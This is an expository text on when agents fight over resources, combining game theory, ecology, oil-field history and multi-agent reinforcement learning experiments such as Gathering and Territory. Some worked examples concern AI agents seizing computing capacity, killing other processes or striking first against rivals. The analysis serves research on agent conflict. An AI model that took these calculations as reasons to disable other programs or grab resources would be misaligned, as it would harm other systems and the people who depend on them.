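If removing some harvesters helps the group, it matters how many agents do the removing. Perolat and colleagues examined this with a Schelling diagram, a chart named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows how well each of two choices pays as the number of agents making them changes. The following invented payoffs for four agents give the same kind of result:

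| Agents that don't tag | Each tagger gets | Each non-tagger gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | – | 10 |
| **1** | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| **2** | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| **3** | 26 | 4 | 9.5 |
| **4** | – | 3 | 3 |

When an agent switches to tagging, there is one fewer non-tagger, so its new payoff is the tagger's payoff one row higher. For example, when there are two non-taggers, each non-tagger gets 5, but if one of them started tagging, it would get 14. An agent gains by tagging in every such comparison, so the only equilibrium is for all four to tag, and each then gets 10. The average would be higher, at 12.5, if only two tagged.

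In the simulated field, an agent likewise got a higher return by tagging, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium all twelve agents would tag. But the group's average return was highest with partial exclusion, when five agents tagged and seven did not. That arrangement was unstable because each of the seven could have increased its own return by tagging.

The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, when an agent gave up tagging, everyone else's returns fell. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already peaceful, another agent's giving up tagging helped the remaining taggers and hurt the peaceful agents. This is likely because the taggers then faced less resistance, while the peaceful agents had to share the unguarded apples with one more harvester.

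### When a territory is worth guarding

The armed agent in the apple field guarded one area and left the rest. Biologists have a general account of when animals do this, called economic defendability, which Jerram Brown proposed in 1964. An animal should hold a territory only if exclusive use gains it more than guarding costs:

harvest with others kept out − harvest with others let in > cost of guarding

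In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied the idea to people. They argued that people hold territories where resources are dense and predictable enough to be worth the effort of defending them.

Dense food is easier to defend because the animal has a shorter border to patrol. Suppose an animal needs 100 units of food a day. If each square metre supplies 1 unit a day, the animal needs a territory of 100 square metres, which has a 40-metre border if it is square. If each square metre supplies 4 units, the animal needs only 25 square metres, and the border of a square territory is 20 metres.

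Predictability matters because guarding an empty territory takes as much energy as guarding a full one. Suppose keeping others out gains an animal 10 units of food on a day when its territory has food, and guarding uses the energy from 4 units every day. If food is always there, the animal has a net gain of 6 units a day. If food appears only one day in five, it gains an average of 2 units a day and still uses 4, so it would do better to wander and share.

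Evidence from people only partly fits the theory. *Territoriality Among Human Foragers* (Cashdan, 1983) compared published accounts of four Bushman (San) groups in southern Africa. The most territorial group lived where resources were sparsest and most variable, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Four groups are a small sample, but the result suggests that the theory leaves something out.

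People may be able to keep others out without patrolling a border. In what anthropologists call social boundary defence, outsiders have to ask the residents for permission before they use the land. Asking and answering take little effort however large and empty the territory is, so the length of the border no longer matters. The calculation above assumes that residents exclude outsiders by force rather than by right.

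*An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) used a much larger ethnographic database to compare economic defendability with a model in which foragers and their resources shape each other over time. Both models predict that foragers are more likely to claim territory where people live close together, get more of their food from fishing and fight more wars. The data matched these shared predictions, which gives no reason to prefer either model. The link with war fits the idea that people fight over land they can hold, but already being at war may also give people more reason to claim land.

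Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend*, likewise found that defendability does not explain every case of human territory. They proposed considering how profitable food is to collect as well as how abundant it is. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to when agents will guard a place by force, but a poorer guide to when people will treat a place as someone's own.

### Patches, possession and fights between people

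In laboratory games, researchers can change how food is distributed while keeping the players the same. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built a virtual world where ten participants controlled characters that could forage and fight for food worth real money. The food was spread evenly in one condition and grew in patches in the other.

Costly fights were rare when food was spread evenly, presumably because a player could leave a dispute and find equally good food nearby. When food was in patches, the character that arrived first was more likely to win, a pattern that did not appear when food was spread evenly. DeScioli and Wilson interpret this pattern as an ownership convention that the participants developed to deal with costly fights.

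Game theorists explain such conventions with the Hawk–Dove game. Two players want something worth V, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is −3. An intruder who expects the possessor to fight does better to yield and get 0. A possessor who expects the intruder to yield does best to choose to fight and keep all 4. Both can therefore follow the rule "the possessor fights, the intruder yields" without any authority to enforce it, and no fight takes place.

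The rule works only while the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize. With V = 12, an intruder gains 1 on average by fighting a determined possessor, so it does better to fight than to yield.

*Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) tested the convention with people by changing who held the asset in a Hawk–Dove game. Players avoided fights most successfully when the possessor had earned the asset. When possession helped players coordinate, they always settled on the possessor fighting and the intruder yielding, although the reverse rule would avoid fights just as well.

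Relative strength can also affect how people divide up space. Adamson and Wilson (2024), in *Territory in the state of nature*, modelled how people choose their ranges when some places are richer than others, then tested the model in a laboratory. The participants' choices clustered around the predicted equilibrium, and every change in conditions moved them in the predicted direction. Equally strong participants chose ranges that overlapped less.

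People may attack a competitor even where they cannot hold territory. In *Consistent differences in a virtual world model of ape societies* (Wilson, Brosnan and colleagues, 2020), 96 people in eight groups foraged in a virtual world for 35 short "days". Every group had the same total amount of food. Four groups lived mainly on valuable fruit, which grew on trees in two groves and ran out during the day. The other four had a third as much fruit and relied more on low-value grass, which was spread across the world and kept renewing itself.

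An outsider called the "pirate" ate fruit but not grass. A player who attacked it alone suffered a heavy penalty and didn't drive it off. Two attackers together drove it off for the day without a penalty, and three killed it. The four groups with more fruit attacked the pirate 146 times, compared with 56 for the groups that relied on grass, and each fruit group attacked more often than any grass group. The difference grew as players gained experience, and in the second half of the game the fruit groups attacked 70 times and the grass groups 13.

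Players could not guard a tree or keep each other away from the fruit, but they could exclude the pirate by driving it off or killing it. Attacking competitors can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody can fence off the resource, if the competitors are few and do not come back. The experiment changed several things at once, including the amount of fruit, its value compared with grass and how it was spread out, so it can't show how much each contributed.

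### Plots that nobody has to defend

The players in these worlds had to fight or yield. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, tested exclusion by right instead. They put 165 students into 33 groups of five, and each group shared an on-screen grid of 20 by 50 cells. Half the cells started with a token worth one cent. As with the apples in the learners' field, a new token was more likely to appear in a cell with more tokens around it, and an empty grid stayed empty.

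In the first round, anyone could harvest anywhere. Every group stripped the grid, taking 82 seconds on average, and then watched an empty screen for the rest of the round. The students collected an average of 180 tokens each, about a third of the 540 they could have had by harvesting slowly.

Before the second round, the researchers gave nine groups private plots, each covering a fifth of the grid. Another 20 groups could buy the same arrangement if at least three of the five members paid 50 tokens each, and nine of them did. The remaining four groups continued without plots. Students could still enter a neighbour's plot, but each token they stole carried a 10% chance of being caught by the computer. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. Stealing a token was therefore worth 0.5 tokens on average to someone not yet caught, nothing to someone caught once, and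 −0.5 to anyone caught at least twice.

The plots made a large difference in the second round:

| Arrangement | Tokens per person | Time until the last harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Plots that the group chose** | 278 | 290 seconds |
| **Plots that the researchers imposed** | 289 | 319 seconds |
| **No plots, after a failed vote** | 178 | 86 seconds |

The extra 100 tokens or so were worth twice the price of a vote. Whether the plots were chosen or imposed made no clear difference. Most of those who paid said they wanted control of their own property or better results for themselves, and only 20% mentioned the good of the group.

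Property rights kept most of the harvest with its owner, even though the computer enforcing them missed 90% of thefts. The students stole about 16 tokens each on average, and 30% of the students stole none. They stole mostly from cells just across the border, and more often when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. They did not tend to steal from those who had stolen from them.

But owners did not look after their plots especially well. A careful owner could have collected about 660 tokens in the second round, more than twice the actual average, and far too little was stolen to explain the gap. Most owners still harvested too fast, even though this now reduced their own future harvest.

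In the third round the plots disappeared, and anyone could again harvest anywhere. Groups that had voted for plots had learned some restraint. They still stripped the grid, but they took 138 seconds to do it, compared with 81 in the first round, and collected 1,002 tokens between them instead of 892. Those who had voted against the plots now collected more than those who had voted for them, because one person's restraint left more for the others.

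People can also create rights of this kind by talking. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), groups harvested in the same kind of environment for three rounds without formal plots. They repeatedly and quickly stripped the resource when they could not communicate, but when they could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly.

Some participants had been in an earlier experiment with private plots. They were better at making rules, but tended to copy the plots they already knew. Participants without that experience needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use, but came up with a wider variety of rules. The title refers to territorial use rights for fishing, under which fishers or communities manage their own areas of the sea.

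The agents that learned to use the time-out beam could not make such agreements and could hold territory only by firing at whoever came near.

### Does exclusion end overuse or start fights?

Economists who favour ownership point out that an owner has a reason to leave some of the stock to grow. But anything one agent can keep for itself is also worth fighting over. The fishery model in which each boat earns a profit of 16 − E shows both effects. A single owner earned 64, while three owners overfished and earned 16 each, or 48 in total.

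Suppose one of the three could shut out the other two at no cost. The remaining owner would stop overfishing and gain 48, while the other two would lose 16 each, so total profit would rise by 16. If the three spent more than 16 in total fighting over who got to exclude the others, they would be worse off as a group than if they had kept overfishing. If they instead agreed to run the fishery as a single owner would and split the profit equally, each would earn about 21 without fighting.

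Exclusion ends overuse only if the owner can expect to benefit from waiting. Suppose an apple is worth 1 now, but leaving it on the tree would yield 1.5 later. An owner who is certain to keep the tree should wait. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will take the tree first, waiting is worth only 0.75, and the owner should pick the apple now. The resource also has to stay within the owner's borders. A crew that spares the young fish in its own waters gains little if its neighbours catch them after they swim away. The apples and tokens in these experiments grew back in the same place, which made ownership unusually effective.

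Even secure exclusion may just move the overuse elsewhere. The only armed learner kept its own territory healthy, but the eleven agents it shut out crowded into the rest of the map and depleted it. Dividing the whole resource, as the students did with their plots, avoids this because everyone has a share.

Exclusion is most likely to start fights when an agent can hold a valuable place by force but nobody has an accepted claim to it. If no one can keep others out, agents have no territory to win, although removing a few competitors may still benefit them, as it did in Gathering. If everyone accepts who owns what, or a third party reliably enforces ownership, agents gain little by attacking. The students with plots, for example, mostly stole a few tokens at the border.

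The evidence for this second effect is weaker than that for exclusion reducing overuse. The tests with patchy food and network ports both found more fighting where a resource was easier to monopolise, but each also changed something else. A better test would put the same apples behind walls with one, two or three doors and count how often armed learning agents attack before and after one of them gains control.

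A narrow door favors whoever is already inside, so its effect on rivalry depends on timing. Before any agent controls the door, it raises the value of getting there first, so agents may race to claim it. Once one agent controls it, others may stop trying to get in, and fighting may decrease.

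## Reversibility: whether what is taken can be taken back

How hard agents race for a room's doorway depends partly on how long the winner can keep the room. If capture is easy to reverse and the room changes hands every hour, taking it is worth about an hour's use. If capture is irreversible and the first agent inside keeps the room forever, taking it is worth far more, and the others get only one chance.

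### Possession, removal and depletion

Possession is permanent if nobody can take the resource back from the agent that got it. Libecap and Wiggins (1984) describe an example from American law, the rule of capture, in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*. Under this rule, a company owns oil once it has pumped it out of the ground, even if the oil flowed from under a neighbour's land.

Removal is permanent if a rival can never come back to compete. In the field of twelve learners, a hit from the time-out beam removed an agent for only 25 steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a harsher group of games called Territory, in which two hits permanently remove a player.

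Depletion is permanent if the stock cannot recover, whoever holds it. Factory of the Commons, another game in the same collection, starts with a limited number of blue cubes and never adds more. One kind of machine turns a cube into an apple and a fresh cube, while another uses up the cube to make two apples. A player with one cube can get two apples now and nothing afterwards, or one apple every time it uses the first machine.

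These kinds of permanence create different motives. Permanent possession rewards agents for being early, and permanent removal rewards them for striking first, because the victim can't hit back. Permanent depletion leaves less to fight over, but it gives careful agents a reason to keep wasteful ones away. In Factory of the Commons, Agapiou and colleagues suggest that two careful players could shove a wasteful one away from the remaining cubes.

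A single act can have both temporary and permanent effects. An agent that kills another agent's process holds the freed memory only until its own task ends, and the killed program can restart, but its unsaved work is lost.

### Races to capture

Suppose a plot of land will be worth 100 once a railway reaches it, and it belongs forever to the first person who settles there. Living on it before the railway arrives costs 10 a year. A settler who comes one year early gains 90, but another can claim the land first by coming two years early, and still gain 80. This continues until someone settles ten years early and gains nothing, so the race uses up the land's entire value even though nobody attacks anyone.

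Less is wasted if the racers have different living costs. If one settler could live there for 5 a year while everyone else needed 10, that settler would only have to arrive slightly more than ten years early to beat the others, and would keep about half the value.

*Original Assignment of Private Property*, an encyclopedia article, cites several studies that criticise first-come ownership as inefficient, including *The Race for Property Rights* by Anderson and Hill (1990). The article also distinguishes possession of a stock from possession of a flow. A settler who owns land can expect its future harvests too, so the race ends once someone claims the plot. Under the rule of capture, an oil company owns only the oil it has already pumped, so the race continues until the oil runs out.

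Oil moves towards wells because each well lowers the pressure around it. A company can therefore increase its share by drilling more wells, partly at its neighbours' expense. Landowners sped up the drilling by granting short leases that expired if a company did not start producing quickly.

Libecap and Wiggins compared two neighbouring fields in Texas. On the Hendrick field, companies drilled with almost no restrictions for nearly a year after its discovery in June 1927. One $57,000 well for every 80 acres would have drained the field rapidly, but they drilled eight, at a total of $456,000. They also had to store the oil they rushed to the surface, and in the first five months of 1928 they spent $3.84 million on storage and more than doubled its capacity to 11 million barrels. On the Yates field, where companies had agreed to limit production, storage held only 783,000 barrels and cost $274,000,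 even though Yates had the greater potential.

Part of the difference may come from the number of companies. In September 1927, ownership of wells was about as concentrated as if two equal companies shared Yates and ten shared Hendrick. A few large companies would find it easier to agree, and each would bear more of the damage from its own pumping.

Racing wastes money, and it can also leave oil in the ground. When companies pump too fast, the field loses the pressure that drives oil to the surface, and much of the oil stays trapped. In the 1920s, a federal board estimated that competitive pumping recovered 20–25% of the oil and that controlled pumping could recover 85–90%. The higher figure was probably too optimistic. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a 1957 estimate of 44% recovery for fields under a single operator and 39% for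 fields only partly unified. Even that gap would amount to 5 million barrels on a field of 100 million.

Some of the spending served only to keep oil away from neighbours. On the Slaughter field in Texas, companies divided the land into 28 operating areas and drilled 427 wells along the borders to inject water and stop oil from crossing. These wells cost about $156 million and would have made no sense if one company had run the whole field.

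Fishing crews can race in the same way even when a limit on the total catch protects the stock. In a "derby" fishery, each fish belongs to whoever lands it, and the season closes when the crews' combined catch reaches the limit. By the early 1990s, the season for Alaskan halibut had shrunk to a few days a year.

Suppose fishing stops for the season when the total catch reaches 1,000 tonnes, and ten boats each catch 2 tonnes a day. The season lasts 50 days and each boat lands 100 tonnes. If one crew buys an engine that doubles its daily catch, it lands 182 tonnes. If every crew buys one, each boat lands 100 tonnes again, in half the time, and each crew has an engine to pay for. If only one crew doesn't buy one, it lands just 53 tonnes. The total catch is the same in every case, so the whole loss comes from the crews racing each other for shares of it.

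### Why a fair division can fail

Agents that would otherwise fight over a resource could agree to divide it and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states sometimes fail to do this. One reason is that states hide how strong or determined they are. Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can force that side to keep it.

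In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several versions of this problem to one mechanism. By fighting, a side that is strong now can lock in an expected share of the resource. If it makes a deal instead, the other side can demand more after growing stronger.

Suppose agents A and B share computing capacity worth 100 a month, with no end date. A fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the capacity and give the winner the rest forever. B would have a 70% chance of winning this month, but A is growing and would have a 60% chance from next month. Both have a discount factor of 0.95 per month, so an income of 1 a month forever is worth 20 today.

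| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| **They fight this month** | 540 | 1,260 |
| **They divide the capacity 35–65 forever** | 700 | 1,300 |
| **B gets everything this month, then A demands more** | 1,026 | 974 |

If they fight now, B can expect 0.7 × 90 × 20 = 1,260. A lasting division of 35 for A and 65 for B would be better for both. But from next month, A could expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 a month by fighting, so it would no longer accept 35, and B could get at most 46. Even if A let B have all 100 this month, B could expect only 100 + 0.95 × 46 × 20 = 974. B therefore attacks now, although both agents know a lasting deal would be better.

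As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. B therefore doesn't need to believe that A is hostile or plans to attack.

Powell shows that sufficiently patient sides will fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resource that fighting destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is more than 0.1. If fighting destroyed 30% instead, B would expect 980 from attacking but could get up to 1,202 by waiting. B would also keep the peace if A's chance of winning rose only to 35%, because B could then get about 1,400 by waiting.

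The problem arises because the gains from victory outlast the deal. Suppose the winner kept the capacity for only one month, the damage lasted just as long, and the two then bargained again. B would expect 63 this month from fighting, and its position next month would be the same whether or not it fought. A could offer B 65 this month, and both would do better than by fighting. Making conquest reversible would therefore remove B's reason to attack before A grew stronger.

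Sometimes a concession changes who is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war both sides wanted to avoid. An agent that asks for permission to stop other programs creates a similar problem. It may promise to use the permission only once, but the others will be weaker afterwards.

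Small concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. The danger comes from a jump in power, such as one caused by losing a mountain pass. In one version of Powell's model, a jump is sure to cause war between patient states only if it raises one side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, that threshold is about 11 percentage points.

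The commitment problem does not explain every war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that in the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state would keep the peace and let its power grow, which is why A never wants to fight in the example above. Yet Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. Fearon also doubts that fear of Russia's growing power caused the First World War by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

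### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift suddenly if whoever attacks first is more likely to win. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) studied how states that only want to be safe can endanger each other. An army that protects one state may threaten its neighbours, and they may arm in response. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as an explanation of how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" end up at war. Agents with unrelated goals can be in the same position.

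Suppose two equally strong agents can divide something worth 100 or fight for all of it, and fighting destroys 10. If it makes no difference who attacks first, each can expect 45 from a fight. Any division that gives both agents at least 45 will hold.

If the agent that attacks first wins 55% of the time, each agent can expect 49.5 by attacking first, so an even split still holds but a 48–52 split does not. If the first attacker wins 60% of the time, each needs at least 54 to hold back. Together they would need 108, so no division is safe. Both would still prefer 50 each to a fight in which neither had the first move, but neither can trust the other to wait. Powell points out that an agent that chooses to bargain gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so choosing to bargain itself shifts power.

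First-strike advantages this large are probably rare between states. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, European leaders, who held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, did not reason that one side would attack no matter what they agreed. A smaller advantage can still make war more likely by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would respect.

Permanent defeat can also discourage attacks. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring the side that moves first, war becomes riskier for any state that mainly wants to survive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage, but as the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare first falls and then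 rises.

### Retaliation and endless retaking

An agent may hold back if its victim can return and retaliate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, suppose the victim of an attack defects at every later step. The attacker gains 1 immediately, then loses 2 at each later step, because it gets 1 instead of 3. With a discount factor of γ, attacking pays only if

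1 > 2γ/(1 − γ)

which means γ < 1/3. Any agent that cares more about the future than this does better to cooperate.

If the attack instead removes the victim forever and lets the attacker collect 4 at every step, the attacker gains 1 per step with no later loss, so no value of γ makes restraint worthwhile. Patience therefore discourages attacks when the attacker expects retaliation, but it can make them more attractive when removal is permanent.

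Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. They cannot keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, because a dead gunslinger can't carry out the threat. But risk to the attacker can deter an attack. If an attack in the example above had an even chance of removing the attacker instead of the target, the attacker would expect only 2 a step and would do better to cooperate.

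Retaliation can restrain an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked and still has some way to respond. Without restraint, agents can endlessly retake the same resource from each other when capture is reversible. Players in Territory claim walls by painting them, and a wall produces reward only after the paint has dried for 25 steps. If two players keep painting over the same wall every 20 steps, neither ever gets any reward from it.

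Even successful deterrence can use up a lot of resources. Powell argues that states may fight because eliminating a threat takes fewer resources than guarding against it forever. Suppose two agents each receive 50 a month but spend 15 of it on defence. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, armed peace is worth 35 × 20 = 700 to each. Now suppose they fight on equal terms, the fight destroys a tenth of the resource, and the winner takes the rest and no longer needs defence. Each can then expect 0.5 × 90 × 20 = 900, so both prefer fighting to armed peace. They would do better still by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

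Final ownership can end both attempts to retake a resource and the effort put into defending it. As with control of a narrow door, though, this happens only after one agent has won the resource.

### What learning agents do when removal lasts longer

The clearest evidence from learning agents comes from Gathering, where agents became more aggressive as removal time increased. Leibo and colleagues call this variable "conflict-cost" and say that agents learn aggressive policies where costly action is possible. The name makes the result sound strange, since people would normally expect agents to fight less when conflict costs more.

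Removal harms the agent that gets hit and gives the attacker time alone with the apples. A longer removal therefore makes a successful attack more valuable, and the result fits the prediction that agents attack more when they can keep what they win for longer.

Both agents faced the same removal time, so they may also have fired to protect themselves, since an agent that would lose more by being hit had more reason to hit first. Giving the two agents different removal times would separate this motive from the benefit of removing an opponent. An agent that fires more when only its opponent's removal lasts longer is responding to that benefit, while one that fires more when only its own removal lasts longer is responding to the danger of being hit.

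Gathering provides little evidence about whether retaliation restrains attackers. Its agents chose each action only from what they could see at that moment, with no memory of earlier steps, so they could not reserve their attacks for opponents that had attacked them. This may help explain why more patient agents attacked more, even though their victims always came back.

### Games in which the loser never returns

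*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform for training very large numbers of agents. In one of its games, also called gathering, agents can eat food or kill each other to have the food to themselves. After training, they rush to the food first, but try to kill each other when two of them come close. The paper is a short demonstration that gives no attack rates and does not compare killing with temporary removal, so it can't show whether the agents attacked because a kill was final. It does show that agents can learn to kill over food when easier food is available at the start.

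The Territory games combine permanent and reversible capture. Once the paint on a wall is dry, the wall has a 1% chance of rewarding its owner at each step, so a player who holds it for 1,000 steps gets about ten rewards. Another player can take the wall by painting over it. Players also have a beam that permanently destroys a wall or removes a player after two hits. A removed player's walls become unclaimed, so the attacker has to claim them before someone else does.

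The table compares Territory with the two apple games in which agents could remove each other for a time:

| Game | Does a removed agent return? | Can others take back what an agent has taken? | Can the stock recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gathering** | Yes, after a set number of steps | No, but new apples are open to anyone | Yes, apples always regrow |
| **Field with twelve learners** | Yes, after 25 steps | No, but new apples are open to anyone | Not during the episode if the field is bare |
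| **Territory** | No | Yes, by painting over a wall | No, destroyed walls never return |

In the version of Territory called Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, so dividing the walls by room is an obvious choice. A player can break into a neighbour's room only by destroying walls that could have earned someone reward. Agapiou and colleagues explain how one invasion could lead to others. The invader leaves its own room undefended, so it becomes rational for a neighbour to move in, leaving another room empty. One of their tests includes a player that does nothing. Whoever removes it and takes its room may then hold more territory than it can defend, which may tempt the others to attack.

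These descriptions cover what the rules make possible, and the report does not measure how often such chains of invasions happen. Its "aggressor" bots also do not show that permanent removal makes agents aggressive, because the researchers trained them alongside other agents that earned extra reward for firing the beam. The bots themselves had no such reward, but they learned in a population that the researchers had deliberately made violent.

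In the first version of Territory, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players had to hold a claimed wall for 100 steps before it gave any reward. The later version cut this to 25. The longer wait gave rivals more time to take a wall back before it gave any. But the way players claimed walls also changed between versions, and neither report compares how much players fought in each.

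None of these experiments compares temporary with permanent capture while keeping everything else the same. Gathering comes closest, but its removed players always returned. Researchers could test this in Territory by returning removed players after 25 steps in one version, after 250 in another, and never in a third. They could also train agents with and without memory. If retaliation restrains attackers, memory should reduce attacks more in the versions where victims return than in the one where they don't.

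## When attacking pays: the four properties in one calculation

The experiments described so far change only one or two of the four properties at a time. The model below uses simple arithmetic to show how all four combine. It is invented for illustration, so its exact thresholds depend on made-up numbers, but the reasons behind them apply more widely.

Two agents gather from a source that yields F units a step, and neither can gather more than 1 unit a step. In peace they split the supply equally, so each gets the smaller of F/2 and 1. An agent alone at the source gets the smaller of F and 1. An attack takes 5 steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and the attacker also loses a total of c units to injury or fuel use. The attack always succeeds and removes the other agent for T steps. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.99.

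Attacking pays if

(harvest alone − harvest in peace) × B > (harvest in peace × A) + c

Here A is the present value of 1 unit per step during the attack, which is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴ = 4.90. B is the present value of 1 unit per step while the other agent is away, which is 21.13 if T = 25 and 4.66 if T = 5.

Suppose F = 1 and c = 0, so each agent gets 0.5 per step in peace and 1 per step alone. If the attack removes the other agent for 25 steps, the attacker gains 0.5 × 21.13 = 10.6 and gives up 0.5 × 4.90 = 2.5. If it removes the other agent for only 5 steps, the attacker gains 2.3, which is less than the 2.5 it gives up. The attacker comes out ahead only if the removal lasts at least 6 steps.

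### Too much to fight over, and too little

The next table keeps T at 25, sets c at 1 and changes the supply:

| Supply per step (F) | Gain from being alone | Harvest given up | Net result after paying c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 1.06 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| **0.6** | 6.34 | 1.47 | 3.87 |
| **1.0** | 10.56 | 2.45 | 7.11 |
| **1.4** | 6.34 | 3.43 | 1.91 |
| **2.0** | 0 | 4.90 | −5.90 |

Attacking is worthwhile when F is between about 0.12 and 1.55, and most worthwhile when the source yields just enough for one agent. The attacker gains less from a poorer source because there is less food to win, and less from a richer one because the victim was partly living on food the attacker could not have gathered anyway. At F = 2 both agents already get all they can use, so the gain is zero.

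The upper limit means a mild shortage isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile. At F = 1.8, the two agents could use more than the source supplies, but each already gets 0.9 a step and could get only 0.1 more by being alone.

The lower limit on supply exists only because of the fixed cost, c. With c = 0, attacking is worthwhile at any supply up to about 1.62, because the gain and the harvest given up shrink together as supply falls. The fixed cost may explain why animals, which risk injury, seem to fight most at intermediate supply, while the learners in Gathering did not.

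An economic model with a different structure also predicts little fighting when there is little to take. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009), people can live directly off what they have or invest it in crops that others can steal. When crops are worth little, people plant none and have no reason to fight. As crops become more valuable, people plant more of them and spend more on theft and defence. Boyce and Bruner mention Nigeria, where the discovery of oil increased conflict, and Darfur, where others have blamed conflict on a drought that made water more valuable. The resource became more valuable in both cases, although its supply had risen in Nigeria and fallen in Darfur.

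How long the victim stays away changes both limits. If it never returns, B rises to 95.1, and an attack with c = 1 is worthwhile at any supply between about 0.02 and 1.88. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attacker values later harvests too little for an attack at F = 1 and c = 1 to be worthwhile, even if the attack removes the other agent forever.

### When use is not rival, or others can step in

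The model assumes that the resource is rival in use, so the agents have to split the supply. If the resource were instead a weather forecast that both could read, each agent would get as much with the other present as without it, so an attacker would give up 5 steps of its own use and gain nothing.

The model also assumes that removing one competitor leaves the source free. Suppose instead that newcomers often take the victim's place, so the attacker is alone for only a fraction e of the 25 steps. With F = 1, the attack is worthwhile only if e is more than 0.23 when there is no fixed cost, or more than 0.33 when c = 1. If a newcomer always arrives at once, e is zero and the attacker gains nothing.

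Removing a victim for longer can make up for poor exclusion. If newcomers occupy the source 90% of the time, an attack at F = 1 with no fixed cost is still worthwhile if the victim stays away for at least 73 steps. But no length of removal makes an attack worthwhile if e is exactly zero or the supply already satisfies both agents. These results depend on the model's assumption that the properties multiply, which no experiment has confirmed.

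### When both agents can fight

So far the victim has been helpless. In Hawk–Dove, the game behind the rule that intruders yield to possessors, both agents can fight. With a prize worth V and harm C to the loser of a fight, the agent choosing the row can expect:

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Yield** | 0 | V/2 |

If C is smaller than V, fighting is the better choice whatever the other agent does. If C is larger, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other, as in Chicken. Agents with no convention about who should yield may then choose at random. Let p be the chance that the other agent fights. Fighting and yielding are equally good when

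p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, each agent fights 40% of the time, so 16% of meetings end in a fight. Each agent expects 1.2, although both would get 2 if they always yielded and shared.

More dangerous fights can leave agents better off. If C rises to 20, each agent attacks 20% of the time, both agents attack and fight in 4% of meetings, and each agent's expected payoff is 1.6. The average injury per meeting falls from 1.6 to 0.8 because the drop in fights outweighs the extra harm in each one.

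In the gathering model, V is the value of having the source to oneself, so it grows with the length of the other agent's removal. C is any harm beyond losing access. If a removed agent only sits out for 25 steps and returns unhurt, C is close to zero and both agents do best to fight. Hawk–Dove also assumes scarcity. At F = 2, two agents that yield would each get everything they could use instead of half, so neither would gain by fighting.

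### Learning who should yield

Agents can learn, without outside help, to avoid mutual fights in a game of Chicken. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate groups of six agents. In each episode the agents met in random pairs, and each chose "hawk" (fight) or "dove" (yield). Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2. An agent could see only which of the other five it was facing.

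The groups settled into pecking orders. In the typical pair, one agent nearly always played hawk and the other dove. Opponents therefore did best against the agent at the bottom of the order, which yielded to everyone.

This reduced fighting without making the agents equal. If each agent chose at random in the proportions that make hawk and dove equally good, it would play hawk 38% of the time and get an average payoff of about −0.8. In a settled pair the average is 1.5, but the dominant agent gets 5 and the subordinate gets −2. If the subordinate switches to hawk while its opponent keeps playing hawk, its payoff drops to −10, so it has no reason to switch alone.

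With these payoffs, settled pairs also do better on average than two doves. Chicken therefore isn't a social dilemma here by Leibo and colleagues' definition, which requires mutual cooperation to give a higher payoff than an even chance of being exploiter or exploited. Taking turns at playing hawk would give every agent an average of 1.5, but the agents couldn't keep track of turns because they had no memory of earlier meetings.

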